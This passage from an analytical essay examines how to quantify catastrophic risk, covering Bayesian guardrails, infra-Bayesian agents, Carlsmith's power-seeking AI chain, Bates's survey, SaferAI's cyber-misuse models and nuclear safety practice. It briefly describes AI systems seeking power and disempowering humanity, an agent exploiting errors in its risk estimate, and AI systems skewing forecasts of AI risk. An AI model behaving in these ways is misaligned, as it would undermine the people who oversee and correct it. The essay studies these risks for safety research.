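Only the original model meets the limit of 0.0002. The operator should next find out whether hazards cluster and how often other drivers hit the vehicle, because these structural questions could change the decision.

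Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same reason. They praise an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. The analysis gives three arguments that it could not: such black holes would decay at once; any that did not decay could not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to cause a disaster; and old, dense stars would not have survived if stable black holes could grow quickly. All three arguments would have to fail for the conclusion that the collider is safe in this respect to be wrong.

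How much a second argument helps depends on how independent it is of the first, as with redundant safeguards. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and a tenth of that chance comes from flaws they share. The chance that both are unsound is then at least 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if they were independent. Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they share, and models built by the same team from the same data probably share many.

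Model averaging combines the results into one number, with a weight for each model. If the operator gives the original model a weight of 80% and the other two 10% each, the average is

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.00055 + 0.1 × 0.0006 = 0.000195

which just meets the limit. Like an average over experts, it hides the disagreement, and slightly different weights would reverse the verdict. New data shift the weights towards models that predict them better, but rare events provide little information. After 20,000 steps without a crash from behind, the weight of the third model would fall only from 10% to about 9%. An average also gives no warning when the true model is missing, since the weights always add up to 1 however badly every candidate fits.

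### The most dangerous plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, and replaces the average of their harm estimates with the maximum. If the correct theory predicts harm but most of the others don't, the average can hide the danger. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this, but gives an implausible theory as much influence as a good one.

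Their method therefore considers only theories that the data leave reasonably plausible. It ranks theories by their posterior probability, which is their probability after taking the data into account. It then keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If τ* is the true theory and

**α < δP(τ*)**

where P(τ*) is its prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. The highest risk of harm under any remaining theory is then an upper bound on the true risk, at every moment and even if conditions change over time.

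Suppose the operator assigns a prior probability of 90% to a hazard rate of 0.001 and 10% to a rate of 0.005, and wants 95% confidence. To cover both possibilities, α must be below 0.005. The operator therefore has to plan for a collision risk of 1 in 2,000 until the posterior probability of the higher rate falls below about 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.001, that takes about 1,300 steps, or 13 trips.

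This works quickly because there are only two theories. With thousands, the true one may have a tiny prior, so α must also be tiny, and many alarming theories remain on the list. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a low α, their guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward, while a high α led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk. They list controlling overcaution as an open problem, along with the computing required and the danger that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

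The method also can't detect a danger that appears in none of its theories, because the bound holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero. Even when the true theory is included, data can't always distinguish it from the others. For example, "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" make identical predictions as long as the sensors work, so data from normal operation can't show which one the system has learned.

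### Sets of models without probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that researchers have developed since 2020, is meant for worlds too complex for an agent to model exactly. It combines ordinary probabilities with sets of possibilities that have no probabilities attached. Each element of a set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and an offset b. The agent judges a plan with payoff f by its worst value over the set:

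**min (λE<sub>μ</sub>[f] + b)**

When an observation rules out some possible futures, their expected value moves into b. This keeps the agent from abandoning a good plan just because part of it is in the past.

The calculation resembles a robust MDP, but the possible worlds can also depend on the agent's policy, for example when pedestrians learn how a vehicle behaves. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent faced a predictor that responded to its policy, and it chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it did not have to discover that the predictor was responding to its policy.

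Another test had two actions, one of which usually gave a higher reward. In risky worlds, that action also carried a chance of a catastrophic loss. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, but the Bayesian agents had to. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the actual world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
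|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent outperformed a Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, it avoided the few catastrophes but had about 100 times the median regret. That higher regret may be acceptable where a catastrophe is irreversible. Aryal and colleagues have so far tested only small problems with no changing state, which are simpler than even the four-state vehicle.

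The researchers also included the trap among the agent's possible worlds. An agent whose set contained only safe worlds would have walked into the trap as readily as the misinformed Bayesian agent. Leaving out probabilities prevents errors in how the agent weights possible worlds, but the agent can still fail if its set omits a relevant one.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The remaining remedy is to check the model while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing observations with the world model's predictions and switching to a simpler backup controller when they disagree, since some systems, such as a moving car, cannot simply turn themselves off. They also suggest permitting the system to operate only for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal, which keeps n small in (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

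When a guarantee depends on p staying below 0.0015, the operator has good reason to keep counting hazards. A commenter on Ammann's essay called such monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

Monitoring works well for the move to the city. In 2,000 steps, or about 20 trips, the old model predicts two hazards, but about ten occur in the city. An alarm set at seven hazards would have about an 87% chance of sounding in the city and less than a 0.5% chance at the first site. The expected number of collisions during those 20 trips is only 0.01, so the operator will probably learn of the problem before anyone is hurt.

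A rise in q is much harder to detect. If q doubled at the first site, the vehicle would still fail only once in about 5,000 trips, and in this model every failure is a collision. The operator could record near misses instead, but would then need evidence that near misses become more common when failures do.

Monitoring also reveals only what the operator records. A count of hazards will not show that they cluster unless the operator also checks the time between them, and it will not reveal the risk of being hit from behind until such a crash happens.

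## Parameter uncertainty in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk use arithmetic similar to that used for the vehicle, but with much less evidence than its operator can gather by counting hazards, staging tests and continually comparing the model with actual road conditions. An analyst lists the events that would have to happen before a catastrophe, assigns each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. For harms that recur every year, such as cyberattacks, some of the inputs are quantities rather than probabilities, and the product is an expected amount of damage.

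Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known example. It covers AI systems that make and carry out plans and seek power in ways their developers did not intend. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and put the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, adapted the steps and asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities.

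| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Assumed, at any date |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Systems that do what people intend are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives them a catastrophic task | Not a step | 62.5% |
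| They meet situations in which they seek power and could do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **18.7%** |

Each column describes a Markov chain without loops, so the formula is a plain product that needs no software to solve. The difficulty is all in estimating the inputs. The vehicle's p came from 20 hazards in 20,000 steps, but nobody can count how often power-seeking systems go on to disempower humanity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI for checking such models. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk.

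Small changes to the probabilities of the steps have a large effect on their product. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities could be 15 percentage points higher or lower, up to a maximum of 100%, the risk would lie between 0.8% and 18%. An interval model would treat these ranges like any others. But the vehicle's ranges came from counts and had a stated confidence level, while there are no data for judging whether 15 points is too wide or too narrow.

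### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to model. Experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, therefore began with cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the expected damage per year is

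**attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success**

The probability of success is itself a product, with one factor for each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network or moving through it.

The team first used incident data and case studies to estimate every input for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each input and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After a group discussion, they gave a second set of estimates. This procedure is a form of Delphi study, a standard way to collect expert judgements.

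With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, a scenario can require 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. The team did not have the resources to do this for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. It also used the model to estimate the ransomware scenario, so that the results could be compared with the human experts' estimates.

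The next step was to turn each estimate into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the researchers used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities, they used a related type called PERT. If a and b are its lower and upper limits and m is its most likely value, its mean is

**(a + 4m + b)/6**

A program then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's distributions, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times.

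In this formula, the width of a range can matter as much as the best guess. If an expert thinks there are most likely 10 groups of attackers but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. With the same best guess and a range from 5 to 15, the mean is only 10. In two of the study's scenarios, the calculated risk was lower with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder some skilled attackers, and to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetric than those for the world without AI.

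On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities made the gap much larger. If all three are 60% lower, for example, their product is about 16 times lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI adds to the total risk were far higher than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as high. The human results were also so skewed that their mean was above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very high results largely determined the average.

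In almost every scenario, the spread of results grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. The researchers also calculated Borgonovo's index, δ, for each of the four main factors and found that all four contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree. Better data on just one of them, such as the number of attackers, would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

Some of the ranges seemed unreliable. Experts whose best guesses are far from everyone else's have reason to give wider ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently without noticing. The language model sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable system than from a less capable one.

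Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their models leave out defenders' responses and entirely new kinds of attack.

### Which average is 1.6%?

Bates also used random sampling. For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, Bates independently drew one survey answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. Bates gave 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

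Many results are low because a single low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the product stays there even if the answer to the remaining question is 100%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The geometric mean of 1% and 100% is 10%, while their ordinary mean is 50.5%. Bates put the ordinary mean of the simulated forecasts at perhaps 15%, roughly nine times the 1.6% figure.

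The choice matters because of a basic fact about independent quantities:

**E[X<sub>1</sub>X<sub>2</sub> … X<sub>n</sub>] = E[X<sub>1</sub>] E[X<sub>2</sub>] … E[X<sub>n</sub>]**

The mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each factor is. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations should therefore be close to 18.7%, the product of the average answers. Replacing each average with a distribution around it does not reduce the mean risk. The fall to 1.6% comes from switching to a different kind of average.

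Howard's argument about uncertain probabilities implies that the ordinary mean is the right one to use for a single event that either happens or does not. Bates took the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people see no sign of alien civilisations. The product there is a number of civilisations, and its mean can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilisations or none, the mean would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. But in Bates's model the product is already a probability, so its mean is the overall chance of catastrophe.

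Each of Bates's simulated forecasts mixes answers from as many as six people, so none of them is anyone's opinion. This counts against a possible defence of the geometric mean, that the forecasts represent different opinions, not different possible worlds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a method that uses geometric means to combine the probabilities of experts who interpret the same evidence differently. When the survey asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%.

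The claim about the 3% threshold depends on who answered, not on the choice of average. For the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, only about 35 to 40% of the simulated forecasts were below 3%.

Bates's practical advice is better supported than the headline figure. If the risk could be either very low or very high, it is very useful to find out which, as it was for the fleet entering a new city. According to Bates, one of the most informative questions is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power.

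### Correlated steps

Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an average chance of catastrophe of 25% if they vary independently, but 41% if they are always equal.

| How the two probabilities are related | Possible products | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
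|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |
| Both high or both low | 1%, 81% | 41% | 9% |
| One high and one low | 9% | 9% | 9% |

If the same unknown fact makes both steps likely or both unlikely, the overall risk rises from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean is 9% in every row because it depends only on the answers to each question, not on the correlation between them. Bates's 1.6% would therefore be the same at any correlation, even though the true risk and the share of low-risk worlds could both change a great deal.

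Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which accounts for dependence between the steps but not for correlated errors in his estimates. For example, someone who underestimates how hard it is to build safe systems may also underestimate how hard it is to contain unsafe ones, and then both probabilities are too low.

The survey may show this effect. If pessimists give high answers to every question, multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the results gives a higher figure than multiplying the average answers. This could explain part of the gap between the 23.2% that respondents gave directly and the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the steps. Bates's sampling removes any such pattern by drawing each answer from a different person. The SaferAI program keeps it by taking all the inputs from one expert at a time, although it still treats the errors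 within each expert's estimates as independent.

Correlations between parameters are harder to account for in models with more inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

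The number of pairs can directly determine the size of the error. Suppose a model multiplies n quantities whose logarithms follow a joint normal distribution, each with standard deviation σ, and every pair of logarithms has correlation ρ. The true mean of the product is then the product of the means multiplied by

**e<sup>ρσ²n(n − 1)/2</sup>**

The last part of the exponent, n(n − 1)/2, is the number of pairs of quantities. With σ at 0.5, each quantity is probably within a factor of 2.7 of its median, which is modest uncertainty for this subject. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the mean by about 8% in a model with three quantities, but would triple it in a model with ten. With ten quantities, a correlation of 0.3 would multiply the mean by 29. The formula overstates the effect for probabilities near 1, which cannot rise much further.

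An analyst could include estimates of the correlations, but experts would have to supply those too. Jackson and colleagues warn that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including them, and see this as a reason to keep models small.

### What the chain leaves out

The estimate depends on the choice of steps as well as on the correlations between them. An analyst who adds ten nearly certain steps to a chain, and cautiously gives each one a probability of 95%, cuts the result by 40% without any new evidence. Bates tested for this effect by merging the six steps into four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

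A low answer to the step about deliberate misuse means that people probably will give an AI system a catastrophic task, yet it reduces the calculated risk because the model covers only systems that are out of control. Some of the simulated worlds with "low" risk are therefore very dangerous, and the 1.6% figure is not the total risk from AI.

Bates also notes that the chain assumes only one advanced AI system. If developers build 20 and each independently carries a 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. Independence is unlikely here too, because the systems would probably share many weaknesses. A single pass through the chain cannot represent multiple systems, whether their risks are independent or correlated.

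One alternative is to ask experts for the overall probability directly. They can then allow for effects that multiplying the steps leaves out, such as criminals launching more attacks once attacks become more profitable. But experts may have quite different scenarios in mind, and readers can't tell this from their answers. Asking about each step makes it easier to see where people disagree. In Bates's survey, the self-described experts' average answers multiplied to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. More than half of that difference came from one step, whether the systems would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 75.9%.

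### Disagreement among forecasters

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Lohn cites the study as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics, a 250-fold difference. The abstract of the study's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), gives 20% and 0.12%, which still differ by a factor of about 170.

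Much smaller disagreements about each step in a chain can multiply into a gap like this. If one person gives each of six steps a probability of 80% and another gives each 32%, neither estimate is extreme for any single step, but their overall probabilities are 26% and 0.1%. The two groups may also have meant different things by a probability, and Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the gap.

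More recent forecasts are closer together, although they concern a somewhat different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the median forecast of four leading language models with that of a panel of experts.

| Forecast made in 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
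|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (September) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel (May and June) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Here the language models gave higher risks than the experts, but in the SaferAI study they gave lower ones. The models and questions were different, but the reversal suggests that analysts cannot correct for a language model's bias by always adjusting its estimates in the same direction.

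In July 2026, a language model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. This is good evidence that models can forecast questions whose answers soon become known, but weaker evidence that they can forecast a catastrophe by 2050, because nobody has been able to score models or superforecasters on such questions. Jackson and colleagues also warn that asking AI systems to estimate the risk from AI could be circular, especially if future systems have reasons to influence the answer.

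### Does sensitivity analysis make the numbers useful?

Sensitivity analysis helped the vehicle's operator decide what to measure next. The factors of a product, like the vehicle's parameters, all have equally large relative sensitivities, so only their uncertainty sets them apart. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms simply add up:

**Var(log Y) = Var(log X<sub>1</sub>) + … + Var(log X<sub>n</sub>)**

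The factor with the widest distribution on a logarithmic scale contributes most to the uncertainty. For the vehicle, that width came from the number of events in the data. Here it comes from how unsure the experts said they were, and the SaferAI study found that experts differ greatly in how they judge their own uncertainty. Ranking the factors by their contribution may therefore mostly show how unsure the experts said they were about each one.

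Jackson and colleagues warn that when the inputs are weak, small changes in assumptions can reverse a model's conclusions. They still find sensitivity analysis useful as a check on the model itself. If changing an input barely changes the result, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least consistent, though neither finding shows that it describes the real world.

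Whether an unstable estimate is useful depends on the decision. Carlsmith's chain gives a range of 0.8% to 18%. A government that accepts this range and would act on any risk above 0.1% does not need a more precise figure. If it would act only above 5%, the estimate is too imprecise to decide by, because the range extends to both sides of that threshold. Reporting only the central value would hide this.

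Some comparisons do not require an estimate of the total damage or risk. In the cyber models, a safeguard that halves the probability of a successful attack halves the expected damage, whether that damage is $1 million or $1 billion, as long as attackers do not respond by trying more often. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models can produce different estimates of total damage but the same conclusion about which measures work best. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) argues that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the risk started at 2% or 20%. This argument still requires an estimate of the reduction, which may be just as hard to defend.

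Checking risk against a safety threshold is much harder, because it requires knowing the absolute level of risk. Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so even perfect estimates for all nine would give only a lower bound on the total. A regulator needs an upper bound to know that the risk is below a limit.

Experiments could replace some of the expert judgements. Jackson and colleagues suggest running randomised trials in which novices attempt a task with or without an AI system, then comparing the results with the experts' estimates for that step. Such a trial could check the experts' estimate of one input for one kind of attacker. Murray and colleagues consider a realistic trial impossible for the most capable state hackers, and no trial can measure the effect of an AI system that does not yet exist.

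## What a safety case should report

A regulator usually has a fixed limit, such as one collision in 5,000 trips, and must judge from the safety case whether a system meets it. How much the regulator can conclude depends partly on how the operator states the result.

### Six ways to state the same risk

The vehicle operator's road data and track tests can support at least six kinds of claim.

| Form | The vehicle's version | What follows for a limit of 1 in 5,000 |
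|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1 in 10,000 | The best guess meets the limit, but it could be wrong by any amount |
| Range | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,800, with at least 90% confidence | Undecided, because the limit lies inside the range |
| Upper bound with a confidence level | Below 1 in 2,800, with at least 95% confidence | The operator has not shown that the vehicle meets the limit |
| Distribution | A mean of 1 in 7,900 and an 11% chance of exceeding the limit | It depends on whether the rule concerns the mean or the chance of exceeding the limit |
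| Map of safe values | Safe wherever pq is at most 0.000002 | Undecided until someone measures p and q |
| Conditional claim | Below 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence, on roads where p is at most 0.00095 | The vehicle meets the limit on those roads |

The range and the upper bound both end at 1 in 2,800, but they have different confidence levels. The range can fail in four ways, because p or q could be above or below its own range. Each of these has a chance of at most 2.5%. The upper bound fails only if p or q is above its own range.

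All of these forms can mislead, by accident or on purpose. A single probability is easy to improve by changing its unit. On the busier road, where p is 0.005, the vehicle has a collision on 1 trip in 2,000. If the operator starts counting every passenger stop as the end of a trip, d might rise from 0.01 to 0.03, and

x = 0.000005/0.030005 ≈ 0.00017

or about 1 in 6,000. The vehicle now meets the limit with exactly as many collisions per kilometre as before. The same trick works on the other forms, so the regulator should fix the unit before anyone calculates anything.

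An operator can narrow a range by lowering its confidence level, so a safety case should report both. With 50% ranges for p and q instead of 95% ranges, the result would run from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 5,600, entirely on the safe side of the limit. But the chance that both ranges contain the true values could be as low as 25%.

Even if a safety case states its confidence level, an operator can run several test campaigns and submit only the best. A vehicle just over the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one campaign at 95% confidence, and up to about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they start, and a regulator could require operators to register hazard tests in the same way.

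The weak point of reporting a distribution is that it depends on the starting assumption, or prior. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 10% chance that a vehicle exceeds the limit. Under the two priors compared earlier, the chance is 11% and 5%, so with the same data the vehicle would fail under one and pass under the other. A regulator who accepts distributions therefore has to specify the prior or ask for results under several.

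A regulator who has traffic counts for a new city can use a map of safe values to check whether the vehicle would be safe there. The map doesn't show where the true values lie, so a mostly green map is not evidence that the vehicle is safe. The share of the map that is safe depends on the range of the axes. About 10% of the vehicle's map is safe if the axes for p and q both run from 0 to 0.01, and 85% is safe if they run from 0 to 0.002.

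The conditional claim in the table comes from the hazard tests alone. They give a 95% upper bound on q of 0.0021, and dividing 0.000002 by that bound gives 0.00095. The operator's best estimate of p on its own route is slightly higher, at 0.001, so the claim does not clearly cover even the road where the operator collected the data.

Conditions in a safety claim become a problem when nobody can check them. For example, "The risk is below 1 in 5,000 provided that real hazards resemble staged ones" may well be true, but it limits the real risk only if the resemblance holds. An operator can make almost any claim true by adding enough such conditions, so the regulator should ask who will measure each one and how.

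### Belief and plausibility

For risks with little or no data, Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts give two numbers in addition to a probability. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. The second, plausibility, is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because you know that two sides don't have one. If you had to give a single probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three sides you have not seen.

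Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is then

**C/(C + N)**

which leaves ignorance out. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe could therefore mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), a well-understood gamble, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which amounts to knowing almost nothing. These are very different messages to a government.

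Lohn uses the same notation to give a possible explanation for the 250-fold gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The concerned group's numbers might be (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) and the sceptics' (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5). They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they do not know. Nobody asked the forecasters the extra questions, so this explanation is untested.

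Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
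|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |

The same two opening figures can give a combined belief from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming, and accepts that no combination rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In an example adapted from Lotfi Zadeh, a critic of Dempster's rule, one engineer is 99% sure that the brakes caused a crash and another is 99% sure that the tyres did. Each gives the remaining 1% to the software. Combining their views with Dempster's rule gives complete certainty that the software was to blame, because it is the only cause both engineers consider possible.

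Lohn also concedes that experts who estimate belief and plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and may be less accurate than when they estimate probabilities, because they have had less practice. The stated aim is clearer communication. How belief and plausibility relate to probability is also a choice. For example, splitting the die's unseen sides evenly between stars and blanks would give 5/12 instead of 1/3.

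A more basic weakness of the two numbers is that they don't help a regulator apply a limit when there is no evidence. A new kind of system with no evidence for or against it has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so a regulator would approve every such system if it acted on belief and reject every one if it acted on plausibility. The pair is most useful as a warning that a probability, whether 25% or 0.1%, rests on very little evidence.

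### Confidence in a whole argument

Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases in general, attaches a probability to the argument itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to part of a case about cyberattacks, whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it: the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even with its safeguards removed, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, since it relies on what the system cannot do rather than on controls over it.

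Confidence here means the degree of belief that the argument supports its claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20 can be 95% confident in the next one. The main difficulty is that frontier AI safety cases lack a forecaster's long record of right and wrong predictions.

Without a record, the analyst assigns a confidence c<sub>i</sub> to each component of the argument and combines them. Assurance 2.0 offers two formulas:

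- Product: c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>2</sub> × … × c<sub>n</sub>
- Sum of doubts: 1 − (1 − c<sub>1</sub>) − (1 − c<sub>2</sub>) − … − (1 − c<sub>n</sub>)

The product assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts uses the union bound again, so it gives a valid lower limit on overall confidence even if they are not. In the cyber case, a fragment with just seven components needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall under either formula. A complete case would be much larger. With 70 components at 99.3% each, overall confidence falls to 61% under the product and 51% under the sum of doubts.

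The component numbers came from a Delphi study in which Barrett and colleagues had language models play all the experts. They value this method mainly because other people can rerun it and read the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a developer's private judgement. But a repeatable procedure may still be wrong, and the language model in the ransomware study gave much lower quantities than the human experts did. Barrett and colleagues doubt that analysts can justify 99.3% for judgements about the future. They found the exercise more useful for finding and ranking defeaters, their term for specific doubts that could defeat the argument.

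A regulator should also be careful with a confidence level such as 95%. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, and is 95% confident in the argument for that claim. If the argument is unsound, the claim doesn't limit the risk, so the overall chance could be as high as about 5%. Moderate confidence in a very strong claim may therefore be less useful than high confidence in a weaker one, a choice that Barrett and colleagues also discuss. In aviation, standards such as DO-178C set how much assurance work is enough for a given level of danger. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides how much work is enough.

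### What nuclear regulators learned

Nuclear engineers have reported calculated probabilities of disaster for half a century. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from falling meteorites.

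In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of the Reactor Safety Study but could not tell whether its central estimates were too high or too low. The group was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because of thin data and poor statistics. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary.

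Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. By then American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown in that time, and its upper bound implies about 15%. One accident isn't enough to tell which figure was closer, but it fits better with Lewis's wider error bounds than with the comparison to meteorites.

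American practice still compares a single number with a limit. An owner who wants to change something at a nuclear plant usually calculates the mean increase in the frequency of core damage, using distributions over the inputs, and checks it against a fixed guideline. Under NUREG-1855, the analyst then looks for assumptions where a reasonable alternative would push the plant over the guideline. The owner has to report these assumptions and either defend them or compensate for the doubt, for instance by monitoring the plant or limiting the change. For sources of risk that the model omits, the owner can add a pessimistic calculation or narrow the application so that the omission no longer matters.

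The guidance therefore responds to Lewis's criticism without claiming that every doubt can be quantified exactly. Analysts account for parameter uncertainty when they calculate the mean, and list doubts about the risk model beside it as named assumptions with known effects. This suits AI quite well, since most of the doubts there concern the risk model.

### What AI companies report in 2026

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but leaves the form open, so an estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". Two other requirements are more demanding. The criteria for accepting a risk must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such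 as the possibility that tests underestimated a model's abilities, and signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

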